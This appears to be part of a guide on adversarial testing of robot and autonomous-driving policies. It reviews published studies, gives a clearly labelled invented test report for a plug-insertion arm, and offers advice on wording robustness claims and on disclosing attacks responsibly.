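In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020) trained a braking assistant and a cruise control for a car that follows another on a motorway. Falsification means searching for a case that violates a written requirement, which here was that the car must never hit the one in front or drive backwards. During training, they repeatedly used a cross-entropy search to look for movements of the leading car that made the current policy violate this requirement, then trained the policy on those movements.

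The team trained ten policies with different seeds for each method, then tested them on 28,037 held-out scenarios based on recorded German traffic and an equal number of random scenarios. The braking assistant trained by falsification collided in 0.015% of the recorded scenarios, compared with 2.70% for one trained against a reinforcement-learning adversary and 4.59% for one trained without an adversary. The cruise control trained by falsification had no collisions in either set. These aren't failure rates for real roads, because the team left out cars that changed lanes and lengthened the recordings by adding a reversed copy.

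The team did not search the final policies for failures because, they explain, a policy is "destined" to earn a low reward in falsified scenarios. That is a good reason not to measure average performance on such scenarios, but it doesn't justify leaving out the search, because a sound policy should be able to avoid the collision. The team starts the leading car at a safe distance so that scenarios remain solvable.

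Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving Policies*, trained two cars to cross a T-junction in the CARLA simulator, then trained an adversary to drive a third car and disrupt them. One version of the adversary earned rewards for collisions and for leaving the road, and another only for leaving the road. Sharif and Marijan retrained the two cars separately against each version and tested them against that same version for 50 episodes. The table gives the average rate of collisions with other cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

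| Adversary's reward | Car 1 before | Car 1 after | Car 2 before | Car 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Leaving the road only | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Retraining against the collision-seeking adversary made collisions more frequent, although both cars went off the road less. Sharif and Marijan discuss this in their results, but in their abstract they report only that retraining reduced collisions and steering errors. They could have tested each retrained pair of cars against the other adversary, which they had already built. The original cars never hit another car when there was no adversary, but Sharif and Marijan don't report that test for the retrained cars, so readers can't tell whether retraining made ordinary driving worse.

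### How published studies compare

The table applies the main parts of the reporting list to these four studies and five from earlier sections.

| Study | What entered retraining | Test after retraining | New search of the retrained policy | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagar and colleagues (RoboMD) | Probably three variations | 12 or 21 known variations | No | List of test variations, rollouts, seeds |
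| Lu and colleagues (sensor attacks) | Six camera attacks at all strengths | The same six at medium strength | No | Strong attacks, hardware results |
| Wang and colleagues (falsification) | Failures found during training | Recorded and random traffic | No | A search of the final policies |
| Sharif and Marijan (T-junction) | Driving against one adversary | The same adversary | No | The other adversary, driving without one |
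| Goel and colleagues (plug shapes) | One or five CrashShapes and the ordinary plug | The same shapes | No | Shapes outside the training set |
| Zhao and colleagues (scenes) | Successful attempts in 80% of each search's scenes, and some original data | The other 20%, from all three searches | No | A search of the retrained policies |
| Srikanth and colleagues (instructions) | Eight of every ten instructions | The other two, from all three generators | No | Instructions written against the retrained policies |
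| Watanabe and colleagues (spotlights) | Random image changes | Spotlights, grey images and colour tasks | Unclear | Which policy each spotlight was optimised against |
| Liao and colleagues (*VLAMotor*) | Further data, after a first test | 1,200 new scenes | New scenes, but no second method | Results from a different search |

None of the nine papers clearly reports a new search for failures in the retrained policy using a method that was not used in its training. Most of these researchers wanted to show that a training method works, and their tests are reasonable for that purpose. The same tests would give a company much weaker support for claiming that a robot is ready to deploy.

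### A model report for the plug company

The report below covers the plug company's policy after one round of retraining. Every figure is invented. Most come from the earlier examples, with a few details added to complete the report.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The policy succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts for every combination of plug shape, socket position, starting position and lighting within the stated ranges |
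| Retraining data | All 150 scenarios flagged by the first search, out of 2,000 |
| Held out | The three searches below. The company fixed their methods and budgets before retraining. It held out no found failures |
| Search A | Evolutionary search over plug shapes, 12,800 rollouts, one seed |
| Search B | Quality-diversity search over positions and lighting, 8,600 rollouts, one seed |
| Search C | Random sampling of all four variables, 8,600 rollouts (ten in each of 860 scenarios), one seed |
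| Searchers' knowledge | The retraining recipe and detailed records, but not the policy's code. The developers learned nothing until the searches ended |
| Controls | All three searches found failures in the original policy. A and B found planted faults that covered one ten-thousandth of the range, and C did not |
| Results | From the same ten starting scenarios, A broke two, B broke two others and C broke none. Unbroken: 80%, 80% and 100%. Combined: 60% |
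| Failure mode 1 | A wide rim catches when the socket is near the edge (two starting scenarios). It can scratch the socket |
| Failure mode 2 | The arm runs out of time when it starts far away (one starting scenario). No damage |
| Failure mode 3 | The arm misses the socket in light between the trained settings (one starting scenario). It can crack the casing |
| Confirmation | In each broken scenario, the policy succeeded in fewer than half of 30 new rollouts |
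| Trained scenarios, rerun | Original policy 52%, retrained policy 90% |
| Ordinary performance | On the same 100 random scenarios, original policy 80% (95% interval 71% to 87%), retrained policy 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Not tested | The physical arm, pulled cables, bent pins, dust on the camera, and other retrained copies |
| Conclusion | The policy is better on average, but the claim is false. The company will not release this version |

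If the company reported only the trained scenarios and ordinary performance, the policy would look ready for release. The four broken scenarios show that the policy still fails reliably in some permitted conditions, and the engineers can see from the severity entries that they should deal with the cracked casing first.

Search C still belongs in the results despite its poor result on the planted faults. Its 860 scenarios had only about an 8% chance of hitting a fault this small, so a reader who knows that result can give C's clean score little weight.

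### Wording the claim

A claim should go no further than the test behind it. The plug figures in this table are again invented.

| Unsupported wording | Supported wording |
|---|---|
| "The policy has no remaining failures" | "These three searches found no failures within this budget and these ranges" |
| "Retraining raised success from 37% to 90%" | "On the 150 trained scenarios, the original policy scored 52% when rerun and the retrained policy scored 90%" |
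| "The robot fails less than 1% of the time" | "With no failures in 300 random simulated scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the simulated failure rate is about 1%" |
| "The policy can handle new plug shapes" | "The policy succeeded in at least nine of ten rollouts with each of 20 unseen plugs" |
| "The policy is robust to lighting" | "One stationary spotlight did not clearly reduce success on tasks that don't depend on colour" |

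The last row is based on Watanabe and colleagues' simulated results for the augmented policy. Their search couldn't move the lamp horizontally, and the light stayed constant throughout each episode. A claim that the policy is "robust to lighting" would also cover moving shadows, flickering lamps and light from the side, none of which the search included.

A claim about lighting should also describe the camera. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a low-cost arm before and after the room light fell by a factor of 11.5. The camera images were barely darker, so the paper attributes its result more to the cameras than to the policies. A result obtained with automatic exposure, as in Watanabe and colleagues' hardware tests, may not hold for a camera with fixed exposure.

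### Withholding details that could be misused

Publishing most found failures carries little risk of misuse, because few people could do harm by learning that a wide rim catches on a socket. A working attack is riskier to publish. Lu and colleagues' sensor attacks made a physical arm drop objects and collide with its surroundings.

They published their code and attack settings. This seems reasonable because the eight attacks came from earlier security research, and other developers need the details to test their own robots. A company that discovers a new attack on robots already working in factories has a stronger reason to delay publishing until operators can protect the robots.

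In that case, the company could withhold the exact signal or pattern and the software that produces it. It should still publish the kind of attack, the equipment and access it requires, how often it worked, and how much harm it could do. The company should give operators this information first, along with any temporary protection, such as a cover for the camera. It should also set a date for publishing more, so that the restriction doesn't become permanent.

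Withholding the details makes the claim harder, but not impossible, to check. Before the test, the company can put its list of held-out scenarios in a private file and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Scenarios made up of a few numbers are easy to guess, and an outsider could test each guess against the fingerprint. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. The company can later use the fingerprint to prove that the list hasn't changed, but not that the reported results are true.

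An outside tester can check the results by signing a confidentiality agreement and rerunning a random sample of the withheld scenarios. If one in ten of the company's entries were wrong, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance of including no wrong entries. The tester should choose the sample, because the company could otherwise offer only scenarios whose entries it knows are correct.

Other researchers may not get access to the sealed file, but they can still test the search method if the company publishes it with a harmless planted fault. If the company's search software is dangerous to release, an independent team can run its own search on the same version of the policy. That team doesn't need to see the withheld failures, and it may find others that the company missed.
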